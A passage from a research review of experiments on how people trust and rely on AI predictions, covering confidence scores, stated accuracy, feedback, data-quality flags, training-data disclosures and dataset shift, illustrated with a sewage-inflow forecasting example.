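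Many models also attach a confidence score to each prediction. In principle, these scores are more useful than an average accuracy figure because they can show which predictions to doubt. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added them to the speed-dating task and recruited 1,224 people. Half saw confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and the rest saw scores between 80% and 100%. The advertised accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases right. In the second half of the experiment, everyone saw the same yes-or-no predictions, of which 80% were right.

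The table gives the effects in the second half, in standard deviations.

| What differed | Belief that the model's prediction was right | How often people switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence in each prediction | 0.56 | No reliable effect |
| Advertised accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

High confidence scores made people believe the predictions more but did not make them follow the model more. This may be because people change their answer only once their belief passes some threshold. Or, when asked how much they believed a prediction, they may have repeated the confidence score they had just seen, because the question used the same scale. The comparison was also between people who saw only high scores and people who saw only low ones, so it is weak evidence about whether someone would follow a model's high-confidence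 predictions and ignore its low-confidence ones.

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour, and here it misled people. In the second half, the model was right 80% of the time for everyone, while participants alone managed about 63%. Those who had seen it score 55% therefore lost accuracy by ignoring it. Rechkemmer and Yin warn against relying so heavily on a few cases. As in the earlier experiments, stated accuracy made people switch to the model's predictions more often only if they had also seen the model do well.

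### When a stated figure changes nothing

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, ran experiments comparing advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Explicit accuracy figures increased the use of advice from all three sources, and people used the more accurate sources more, whatever their type. This suggests that stating accuracy can help people calibrate their trust, at least where someone can supply an honest figure.

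In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, on the other hand, stating the AI's accuracy made almost no difference. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) In the experiment, 377 people judged 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommend "over" or "under", and then estimated the probability again. They weren't told the true ages during the experiment. About half of the participants read that the AI was right approximately 76% of the time, along with its success rate for each age group, but they revised their answers in much the same way as everyone else.

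A stated accuracy of 76% may be too close to what people already assume to change how they act. In a survey at the end, people who had read the figure put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who hadn't read it. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since people who read nothing about the model behaved like those who read that its accuracy was 60% or 70%.

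Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and their second answers were in 66.2%. The AI was right in 76.3%. Copying the AI every time would have beaten the final answers of 91% of participants.

Participants also revised their estimates too much when they were nearly certain and too little when they were undecided, judged by Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief with the known reliability of new evidence. People who were nearly certain that a face was under 21 put the probability of its being 21 or older at 2.5% on average. When the AI disagreed, they raised it to 32%. People just below 50% raised theirs by only about 8 percentage points. Given the AI's published success rates, someone at 2.5% should have moved to about 7%, and someone at 45% to about 69%. The large revisions may have been more reasonable than this comparison suggests, because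 people who say they are 97.5% sure are often wrong more than 2.5% of the time. The small revisions are harder to defend, since undecided people had the most to gain from advice.

### Feedback on an assistant that is always wrong

Neither accuracy in the photograph task nor people's use of the AI improved over the 160 rounds. Participants were not shown the true ages, so they had little to learn from. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their four experiments concerned advice on questions with known answers, not forecasts.

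In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer.

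The second experiment left out the feedback. The third tested versions with and without feedback, and its fifth question was one on which the student was harder to persuade, having answered it correctly with about 95% confidence. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Student's confidence in the original answer | Feedback | After four right answers from the model | After four wrong answers |
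|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| High | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied far more on the accurate model than on the inaccurate one when they received feedback. Without feedback, the model's record had no detectable effect on their final answers.

Even with feedback, reliance on the model seldom fell to chance. Unsure people sometimes change their minds anyway, so Jones and colleagues used the students' stated confidence to estimate how often this would happen. For low-confidence questions, the estimate was about 40%, but 61% sided with a model they had just seen fail four times. For high-confidence questions, the estimate was about 3%, and 21% sided with the model. The 21% was not significantly higher than the estimate, but the group had only about 50 people, so this is weak evidence that reliance had disappeared.

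The students' opinions were better calibrated than their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still accepted its final answer.

Trust also began high. In the fourth experiment, people adopted a language model's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the model had given four correct answers, people adopted its answer 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. In these experiments people mostly kept their trust or lost it, since it began too high for a good record to raise it much.

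This looks like the opposite of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. One difference is that the language model could give arguments for its answers. In a version of the third experiment where it gave no reasons, only 6% followed it after four mistakes. A bare number on a control-room screen is more like that version, so an operator may give up on a poor forecast sooner than the conversations suggest.

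There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to forecasts. The students earned nothing for correct answers, and the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Their confidence moved by 33 percentage points on average in the final conversation of the first experiment, whereas Jones and colleagues put the usual figure at around 10 in comparable studies, one of which used forecasting questions.

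People can be slow to learn how accurate an AI is even when they see the results. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. People revised their beliefs about it in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if someone believes an AI is 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen 8 successes in 10 cases, and then sees 5 successes in 10 more, their belief should fall to 13 out of 20, or 65%, under Bayes' rule. At half the rate, it would fall only to 72.5%.

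The participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate began the next task 3 to 4 points more optimistic. Similarly, people who see an inflow forecast do well on dry days could trust it somewhat more than they should during a storm.

### Forecasting with a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether it helps people forecast if they can ask a chatbot for a prediction, question its reasoning and ask again. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, so neither they nor the chatbot could look up the answers. The quantities included the rouble's exchange rate, the number of commercial flights in operation and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean.

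Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, a strong model at the time but long since surpassed. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They instructed the other group's assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts. Participants had to consult their assistant at least once and could otherwise use it as they liked.

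The overconfident assistant was a much worse forecaster than the careful one, which was closer on all six questions. When asked directly, the overconfident assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, and the careful one by 20%.

Yet people did about equally well with either assistant. Their average error, in standardised units, was 0.68 with the careful assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one, a difference that was not significant. Both assistants appear to have helped, since these errors were 24% and 28% lower than the control group's average of 0.89.

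Much of the tie came from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without it, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and dropping one of six questions is a big change. Still, removing one question changed the result, which shows that six outcomes can establish little.

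Such a bad forecaster may have helped because users discounted its numbers but used its reasoning. They clearly did not just copy it, since their errors on the migrant question were slightly smaller than the control group's. That would have been very unlikely if most had accepted a forecast nearly six times too high. Another possibility is that many participants had no idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a poor forecast might save them from a wild guess. Few people know, for example, how many commercial flights operate on a given day. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, average errors on some questions differed between groups by a factor of up to a thousand, which supports this explanation.

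The experiment can't show whether people trusted the better assistant more. Each participant used only one assistant, and Schoenegger and colleagues compared forecast errors, not how far people moved towards the advice. The control group also had a chatbot, so the gains are relative to a weaker assistant, not to people working alone. The outcomes were more than five weeks away, so participants couldn't find out during the session how accurate their assistant was.

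### Why forecasts teach slowly

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the truth within minutes. Someone who relies on forecasts has to wait for the event, and then needs many events. Suppose a planner wants to know whether a system that is right 80% of the time really beats a benchmark of 70%. She uses a test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of outcomes she needs is about

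n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 152

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Collecting the required outcomes takes five months with daily forecasts or nearly three years with weekly ones. If the 70% is a second forecaster's record from different days rather than a fixed benchmark, she needs about 290 outcomes from each forecaster.

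Counting hits also ignores the size of the errors. If the forecasts are quantities, she can compare those sizes and detect a large difference much sooner, though small differences still take a long time. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, about 20 nights would usually be enough to tell a typical error of 10 million litres from one of 5 million.

Users sometimes never see the full outcome a forecast was meant to predict. A shop that orders 50 umbrellas and sells them all does not learn whether customers wanted 55 or 90, so it cannot fully judge a forecast of 80. The model may also change before users have seen enough forecasts to judge its accuracy. If a developer retrains it every quarter, each version makes only about 90 daily forecasts.

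The most important forecasts are often the rarest. If the sewage works has 15 serious storms a year, collecting 150 storm forecasts will take ten years. The operator could collect forecasts for dry nights much faster, but she would learn little from them about whether to empty the tank.

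## What happens when the quality of the input data is shown

A forecasting system with an excellent record can still be wrong on a given night because a gauge has failed. The yellow label on the sewage operator's screen applies only to the current forecast, and she can read it hours before she learns how much water arrived. The label helps her only if the check behind it works and she responds sensibly.

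### From a fault to a response

Suppose the upstream gauge normally reports every 15 minutes. If an hour passes without a reading, the software shows a flag, a data-quality tag that appears only when a check fails. Late and missing readings are easy to catch this way, but to catch implausible ones, someone has to write rules about which values make sense. *Data Guards* (Sultanum, Bromley and Correll, 2024), a study of how people come to trust data, gives examples of such checks, including tests for empty values, percentages that don't add up to 100, and values outside a field's limits.

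Some faults pass every check of this kind. A gauge that is stuck at yesterday's level or reads 10% low still reports on time, and its readings look normal. Tighter limits would catch more faults but would also reject more genuine readings. Genuine readings are most likely to look implausible during record storms, when the operator most needs them.

Many models can't run when a reading is missing, so developers have the software fill the gap with an estimate, such as the last known value or the average of nearby gauges. The forecast then looks as complete as it would if no reading were missing. *To impute or not to impute* (Chen and Cummings, 2025) surveyed 70 machine-learning researchers and engineers and found that most did not make informed decisions about how to treat missing data. The survey covered training data, but developers who give little thought to gaps there may not plan carefully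 for gaps in live readings either.

The display can also change how reliable the same data seem. Work by Song and others, cited by Sultanum and colleagues, suggests that leaving missing values out of a chart has a different effect from showing estimates in their place.

Even a correct flag can be hard to interpret. "No reading for six hours" describes the gauge, but the operator needs to know how much worse the forecast is without that gauge's data. The forecast may be almost as good as usual if the model relies mostly on radar, or nearly worthless if the gauge normally gives the first sign of a surge.

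A label such as "unverified" is even more ambiguous. In the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, most of the numbers that a cautious checker could not verify had a traceable source. Readers who treat "unverified" as "false" would reject a lot of sound work. But a lax check lets misattributed numbers through.

Finally, the operator has to notice the flag and decide what to do about it. People who are looking for something else can overlook obvious faults. Sultanum and colleagues cite a study by Yanai and Lercher in which people who approached a dataset with a specific hypothesis were less likely to notice dramatic problems in it.

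### How often a flag must be right

Suppose again that the operator's typical error is 10 million litres and the software's is 5 million, so she rightly gives the software's forecast a weight of 0.8. Then a flag appears for a fault that would double the software's error to 10 million litres. If the fault is real, she and the software are equally accurate, and the best weight falls to 0.5. The table shows the mean squared error of her final estimate if the two errors are independent.

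| Weight on the software | The fault is real | The flag is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 100 = 68 | 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 50 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 25 = 31.25 |

Cutting the weight to 0.5 reduces the error by 18 if the fault is real and increases it by 11.25 if it isn't. If the flag is right with probability p, the cut pays when

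18p > 11.25(1 − p), or p > 11.25 / 29.25 ≈ 0.38

Because faults are rare, it is hard to make a flag that is right 38% of the time. Suppose a serious fault occurs on 2% of nights, and the check catches 90% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other nights. The check then flags real faults on 1.8% of all nights and raises false alarms on 4.9%, so only 27% of flags are right. An operator who cut the weight to 0.5 at every flag would do worse than one who ignored them all. For the cut to help, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 3%.

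She would do better still with a smaller cut. When 27% of flags are right, the best weight after a flag is about 0.69, which gives a mean squared error of 31 on flagged nights, compared with 33 if she ignores the flag and 36 if she cuts the weight to 0.5. So she should lower the weight somewhat even when flags are unreliable, but she can choose the right weight only if she knows how often past flags were correct.

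All this assumes that the fault doesn't affect her own estimate. If she uses the same gauge and its failure doubles both errors, hers to 20 and the software's to 10, the best weight is still 0.8. She then has no reason to favour her own judgment, but she should keep more spare room in the tank.

### Tags in the laboratory

Most experiments on data-quality tags have been about choices between options, not forecasts. Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, gave people a small set of alternatives on paper. Some saw no information about the quality of the data, some saw a two-level rating, and others saw a numerical score. When the alternatives were clearly different, the tags changed which one people preferred, and the group still agreed on a favourite.

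In *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, Shanks (2001) moved the task to a computer and increased the number of alternatives to 100 rental apartments. Some of the participants, who were undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, saw an accuracy score from 0 to 100 for each type of information, such as rent or commuting time. The score for commuting time was particularly low. Shanks designed the data so that one apartment was clearly the best choice for anyone who did not know about the quality problem.

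The software sorted the apartments in one of two ways. The additive method gave each apartment a score for every attribute the student selected and ranked the apartments by their totals. Elimination by attributes sorted the apartments by the student's most important attribute and used the next one only to break ties.

Whether leaving out doubtful data changes a decision can depend on how the person compares the options. In a made-up example, a student is choosing between apartment A, which scores 90 for commuting, 70 for rent and 60 for size, and apartment B, which scores 60, 80 and 40. If the student adds up the scores, A wins by 220 to 180, and it still wins by 130 to 120 without the doubtful commuting times. If the student instead eliminates apartments one criterion at a time, A wins when commuting comes first, but B wins when the student drops commuting and starts with rent.

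Consistent with this pattern, the tags significantly changed the students' choices under elimination but not under the additive method. Many students said they ignored commuting time because the data were poor. The tags raised the average decision time from 6.1 to 9.1 minutes with the additive method, while students using elimination took about 7 minutes with or without tags. Shanks suggests that students using the additive method found it harder to decide what to do about a bad attribute, since good scores elsewhere could make up for it.

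Shanks also concluded that the tags did not reduce agreement within the groups, but the published numbers cast doubt on this. For elimination, the test statistic for agreement is 4.286, which would give a p-value of about 0.04 in a two-by-two comparison. The printed p-value is 0.609, the same as for students' confidence in their decisions. This looks like a copying error, so agreement may well have fallen.

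Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality Information*, studied how experience and available time affect people's use of tags. Their main finding was that professionals used the tags more than novices did. Even so, Fisher and colleagues concluded that companies should give tags to managers who lack experience in the particular field. This makes sense if general experience helps people use tags, while people who know the field already have an idea of which numbers to doubt. For example, an operator who has worked with a gauge for ten years may already know that it sticks in frost.

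### Slower decisions and the same favourite

The early tags came with little explanation beyond a word such as "reliability" or "accuracy", so people may have understood them differently. To address this, Price and Shanks (2011), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, drew on interviews with nine people who made data-based decisions at work. The interviewees preferred a traffic light to a number, and they wanted to know what the tag meant and how it was worked out. One said she would not trust a tag without that explanation.

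Price and Shanks then repeated the apartment task with 62 postgraduates, using a red light to mark the commuting times as poor data.

| Result | Additive, no tags | Additive, tags | Elimination, no tags | Elimination, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the group's favourite apartment | 12 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 14 | 6 of 17 |
| Average decision time in minutes | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

With each method, the same apartment was the favourite with and without tags. The only statistically significant effect was that people took longer with the additive method. Price and Shanks also saw signs of weaker agreement, and they advised caution about introducing tags in practice.

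These groups were too small to rule out a large effect. With the additive method, the share who chose the favourite fell from 80% to 50%, but with about 15 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a fall of about 60 percentage points. The tags may have changed some people's choices, but too few of them agreed on an alternative to create a new favourite.

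The participants' explanations are better evidence that most of them disregarded the warning. Nearly everyone understood the red light, but 29 of the 33 people who saw tags used the commuting times anyway, and only two ignored them because of their poor quality. Those who used them said that commuting time was too important to leave out, that they could check it when they visited the apartment, or that the times given were probably not far wrong. One pointed out that there was no other information about travel time.

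Price and Shanks asked 13 other people to think aloud while using the additive method, to find out why people took longer over tags that they mostly didn't act on. The seven who had tags spent 29% of their time working out the task and which attributes to search on, compared with 16% for the six without tags. Six of the seven still used the commuting times. Two people used them after repeatedly saying that they shouldn't.

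### Why the results differ

People used data quality tags least in the study with the most carefully designed tags, even though clearer tags should have made people more likely to use them. Price and Shanks suspect that commuting time had become more important to people since the earlier experiments because petrol prices and traffic had increased. One of their interviewees had suggested that tags matter only for moderately important data, because people will use critical data even when its quality is poor and ignore trivial data even when its quality is good.

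The sorting method can then explain much of the remaining difference. It affects choices only if people are willing to drop the doubtful data. Many students were willing in 2001, and their choices changed under elimination, but almost nobody was willing in 2011, so the method made little difference.

It also matters whether people can give doubtful data less weight without dropping them entirely. One decision strategy in the 1999 experiment, a weighted sum, allows this in principle. Shanks's software only let people include an attribute or leave it out. Someone who cares a lot about commuting time can reasonably keep a rough estimate of it, so keeping the estimate doesn't necessarily mean they ignored the tag.

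Instructions can lead people to use data quality tags. In *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata*, Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014) asked 135 students to rank digital cameras. One group saw tags showing how accurate each attribute's weight was and received a method for taking that accuracy into account. Their top choices differed significantly from those of students without tags, regardless of experience or task complexity. However, this mainly shows that students will apply a method they are given.

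The instructions did not prevent disagreement. On the harder task, which had seven cameras and eight attributes, 76% of students with less than two years of work experience chose their group's favourite when they had no tags, compared with 52% of those with tags. Among students with more experience, the tags had no significant effect on agreement.

Agreement is a poor measure of success, because a group can agree on a bad choice. *Determining the use of data quality metadata (DQM) for decision making purposes* (Moges, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, 2016) also measured accuracy. People who already knew something about data quality used the tags more and made more accurate decisions than those who didn't, although using the tags made people less efficient. Training might therefore help, but the knowledgeable participants may have been better at such tasks for other reasons.

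### From apartments to forecasts

A forecast user has a harder problem than the students choosing an apartment, who could remove the commuting times and see the effect on the ranking. The operator can't remove the silent gauge from the software's forecast. She can only give the whole forecast less weight, and she may not know how much it depends on that gauge. The software could help, for instance by running the model again without the gauge and showing both results.

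Other differences make flags more promising in a control room. An operator sees them often enough to learn which ones matter, while the students saw their tags only once. Her mistakes can also have worse consequences. Price and Shanks thought that people might use tags more in emergency rooms or disaster relief, where bad data can cause immediate, serious harm, but they did not test this.

Showing data quality would probably slow down people using AI forecasts too, which would be a particular problem for someone who has to decide quickly. People would probably also still use doubtful data when they have nothing better. An operator whose only forecast is flagged may use it anyway, as the students did with the commuting times.

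A search found no experiments that showed data-quality flags beside machine forecasts. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, comes closest. It varied how an AI tool presented the uncertainty in its estimates of drivers' earnings, but nothing warned the drivers of faults in the data behind those estimates. The different presentations did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

A direct test would need both correct flags and false alarms. If a flag makes people rely less on every forecast that carries it, this would look like a success in a study without false alarms, even though it would make decisions worse when the flagged data were sound. Researchers would also need to measure how much weight people give the forecast, since the right response is often to reduce that weight slightly.

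### What dashboard users ask for

Sultanum and colleagues interviewed eight professionals who build dashboards (screens that summarise data in charts) and ten who use them at work. The interviews give some idea of which warnings people would welcome. Users often noticed a problem only when a number looked odd to them, and newcomers find it harder to recognise odd numbers. One user was reassured because no other users had complained.

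Another user said, "I do trust the data because I don't have a choice", but also described distrusting the data until it proved sound. In this report's terms, this is reliance without trust. Better information about the data might not change how often this person uses the dashboard, but it could change what they check first.

Sultanum and colleagues used the interviews with dashboard builders to develop seven kinds of "data guard", features that help people decide whether to trust data. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

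| Data guard | What it provides | What the sewage operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pipeline tests | Results of checks that someone defined in advance | The upstream gauge has sent no reading for six hours |
| Data quality agent | An automatic search for anything suspicious | One gauge has been unusually steady since noon |
| Change alerts | A summary of changes since the user last looked | Engineers replaced a gauge on Tuesday |
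| Explanation and status | A plain description of the data and calculations | A list of the gauges that the forecast uses |
| Data traces | The path from a number back to its sources | The readings behind the 140 million litres |
| Stamp of approval | A record that experts have vetted the data and charts | The chief engineer approved the system in March |
| Crowd wisdom | Comments and warnings from other users | The day shift thinks that one gauge reads high |

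The ten dashboard users then ranked the guards, although some left a few out or gave two the same rank. The stamp of approval came first four times, explanation and status three times, and data traces twice. Every guard was in at least one person's top two. People liked the stamp because it was simple and required no further work.

A stamp of approval from March doesn't show whether a gauge failed tonight, and it may lead people to trust the forecast just as much when one has. Tests and change alerts are better suited to catching new faults, but they require more attention. Sultanum and colleagues warn that false alerts could erode trust and that people would need some way to check the guards themselves, but they did not measure either problem. The rankings show what ten people thought they would find useful, which may not be what would improve their decisions.

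### Recent, complete and possibly wrong

Hjelle, Mikalef and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational decision making and analytics*, recruited a much larger group of 524 people online and gave them four business problems, each with a dashboard. Every dashboard had two versions, designed to differ in qualities such as how complete the information was or how clearly it was presented. In one problem, a company that sells trucks had to choose a site for a new service centre, and the two versions of the dashboard differed only in their colours.

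After each problem, participants rated the information, their satisfaction with it, how complex the task seemed, and how good their own decision was. Those who rated the information as clearer in format (standardised effect 0.40), more complete (0.34) or more up to date (0.31) were more satisfied with it. For example, people who rated the format one standard deviation higher were about 0.4 standard deviations more satisfied, if their other ratings were the same. More satisfied people also thought they had made better decisions (0.41).

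Perceived accuracy had no significant effect on satisfaction (0.07). Hjelle and colleagues point out that the companies were fictional, so participants could do little to check the numbers. Operators often have the same difficulty. They can see that a chart stops six hours ago, but if a gauge reads 10% low, the chart still looks complete and up to date.

The study provides little evidence on whether better data lead to better decisions. Participants rated their own "decision quality", and the main analysis related their ratings to one another. A person who generally felt positive about a dashboard might have rated everything highly. The study did not measure trust, and none of its dashboards included a warning specifically about faulty data.

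### Checking one's own data first

People can judge accuracy more easily when the data are about their own lives. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Whether to trust*, which reports a three-month pilot of a system that recommended ways to sleep better. Ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 recorded their habits and wore or installed devices that measured things such as sleep, light and temperature. A machine-learning model then used each person's data to predict which changes in behaviour would help them most.

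Before seeing any recommendations, participants had to check the data. The system reported what percentage of each day had complete data from each device, and participants had to exceed the 70% target to move on from the trial week. They then compared charts of their data with what they remembered, such as how much caffeine they had consumed. They couldn't check the temperature or light in their bedrooms during sleep from memory, so some changed their behaviour to see whether the charts changed. Others found mistakes in their diary entries. After at least another month of recording, participants were allowed to remove any data they thought were inaccurate, but none of them removed any.

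Frame and colleagues interpret this as trust in the data. That is plausible, since participants had already found and corrected some errors, but they may also have been reluctant to contradict the devices. Without a comparison group that skipped the checks, we can't tell how much the checking contributed.

Trusting the data did not lead most participants to prefer the model. Each person saw its priorities beside those of a simpler system, which applied rules approved by sleep experts to the same data. Both systems scored the possible changes, and participants chose which to make. Frame and colleagues measured relative trust as

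relative trust in the model = average model score of the chosen changes / average rule score of the chosen changes

One participant chose changes that averaged 0.5 on the model's scale and 2 on the rules' scale, giving a value of 0.25. Another participant's changes averaged 2.5 and 2.25, giving 1.1. Only two of the ten participants had a value above 1, so most people's plans followed the expert rules more closely than the model. But the measure depends partly on how high each system's scores tend to be. For one participant, the model put nine of the possible changes in its lowest category, while the rules put only one there.

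Participants might have slept better if they had followed the model more. Frame and colleagues averaged the model scores of each person's chosen changes, counting a change as zero if the person had not improved on their earlier behaviour. Participants with higher averages tended to gain more total sleep, and differences in the averages accounted for 76% of the variation in that gain. Frame and colleagues judged that the model deserved more trust than the rules. The study had only ten participants and no control group, so this is weak evidence that they relied on the model too little.

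The checking also took a lot of time, and the participants, all of whom had university degrees, needed help to understand some of the charts. Frame and colleagues suggest that the method may suit professionals who use the same system often. A sewage operator could test a gauge's chart against a reading taken by hand, much as the participants tested their bedroom sensors, and would then be better able to interpret the next yellow label.

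## What people make of information about training data and sources

The yellow label on the sewage operator's screen describes tonight's gauge readings, but the software also depends on much older data. A machine-learning model learns its rules from training data, which here might be ten winters of rainfall, gauge levels and inflows. Mistakes in those records can spoil every forecast the model makes, and checking tonight's gauges will not reveal them. Developers can disclose the origin and quality of the training data, or show the sources behind a particular output. This information could help people tell good output from bad, or it could just make them trust all of it more.

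### Why good training data are not enough

A model can learn from excellent records, receive correct readings from every gauge, and still give a bad forecast because tonight is unlike the nights it learned from. If the mix of inputs changes but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes, statisticians call the change covariate shift. With x for inputs such as rainfall and y for the outcome, this means

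P(x) in training ≠ P(x) in use, but P(y | x) in training = P(y | x) in use

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers record coughs in hospitals, but people later use it by coughing into their phones, and the phones' microphones may make it unreliable.

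Suppose the inflow software is off by 5 million litres on ordinary nights and by 20 million in violent storms, because its training data contained few such storms. If violent storms make up 2% of nights, the average error is 5.3 million litres. In a year when they make up 20%, it rises to 8 million, even though the model and its training data are the same. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, such as when a new housing estate is connected to the sewer.

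Software can compare new inputs with the training data before the outcome is known. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test that can detect harmful shifts from as few as ten new cases. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) used an online experiment to study how people respond to such information. Participants trusted health predictions less when the predictions came with a low confidence score, and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. This response is sensible if predictions with low scores are wrong more often.

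Unlike such a score, a description of the training data stays the same for every case until someone retrains the model. It may help a manager choose between two forecasting systems, but the operator can't use it to decide whether to believe Tuesday's forecast more than Wednesday's unless she also knows how each night compares with the training data.

### Correct labels and visible bias

Many models learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested whether seeing some of those labels affects trust. They showed 430 online participants a fictitious AI system for reading facial expressions and said it had learned from nearly 10,000 faces labelled by volunteers. The experiment varied three things independently.

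| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Labelling quality | Happy and sad faces with every label right, or with half of them wrong |
| Labelling source | A video of an online worker labelling faces, a labelling page that participants could see but not use, an invitation to label three faces, or a requirement to do so |
| AI performance | No examples, four correct classifications, or two white faces classified correctly and two Black faces wrongly |

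People who saw correct labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale. The source of the labels made no detectable difference. Everyone who was free to skip the labelling did it anyway, and nearly all of them thought it was compulsory, so two of the four versions were the same in practice.

The next table shows how strongly people believed in the AI's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, depending on how credible they found its training data.

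| What people saw the AI do | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Misclassify both Black faces | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible training data did not sustain this belief once the system showed bias. However, people who found the data more credible still felt a stronger emotional bond with the system and were more willing to follow its advice, even after it had failed on every Black face. Chen and Sundar suggest that people may have taken the four examples for a one-time mistake. They also warn that people could rely too much on a system that makes obvious errors. They measured willingness to follow advice with a questionnaire, so we don't know whether people would actually have followed it.

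The experiment can't separate a reaction to bias from a reaction to errors. The biased system got half the faces wrong and the unbiased one got them all right, so an AI that failed on one white and one Black face might have lost just as much trust.

Seeing the labels could not help people in this experiment predict how well the system would perform, because the researchers assigned label quality and performance independently. Still, people's distrust of the bad labels was reasonable. If half the happy faces are labeled "sad" and half the sad faces are labeled "happy", the labels are no better than random, and a model can learn nothing useful from them. But real faults, such as a gauge that reads 10% low, are rarely so easy to see.

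### Noticing who is missing

People are much worse at noticing a skewed set of examples than a wrong label. Chen and Sundar, with Eunchae Jang, ran three more experiments with 769 people in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). In one version, the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad faces were Black. Even if every label were correct, such data would teach a model to associate race with emotion. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People generally judged the system by its performance instead.

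Participants in another study did notice imbalances, probably because they saw them in charts. For the master's thesis *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik (2020) designed question-and-answer pages about training data. The pages covered how the data was collected, whom it represented, its recommended uses, its known problems and general facts such as its release date. Anik showed 27 people a page for each of four imaginary systems. The pages for bail decisions and facial expressions described data with obvious flaws, such as small samples and lopsided demographics, while those for university admissions and speech recognition described fairly balanced data.

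On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median rating was 31 for systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with red flags in their data. Machine-learning experts and beginners gave similar ratings. Two-thirds of participants called the demographic information the most influential part, and several said its bar charts made bias easy to see.

The content of the disclosure mattered to most people. One warned that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". Another had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and would have trusted the system more without the page, which showed that online workers had done it. But 5 of the 27 trusted a system more simply because it came with an explanation, which they saw as an effort to be transparent. Even the systems with red flags scored about 4.4 per question on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral.

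The two groups of systems also differed in purpose. People may distrust software that recommends bail decisions whatever its training data look like, and Anik never paired that system with balanced data. Participants also didn't see any predictions, so the study shows that people can recognise a suspicious dataset when someone summarises it for them and asks them to study it, but not that this helps them spot a bad prediction.

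### More detail about the same model

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, studied software that builds prediction models with little human help. They gave 20 students with machine-learning experience a packet of screenshots about models for approving loans, including several measures of accuracy. Each student also saw a version of the packet with one addition. Half saw charts of how each input was distributed, such as the number of people in each age group. The others saw a diagram of how the software had combined and transformed the inputs.

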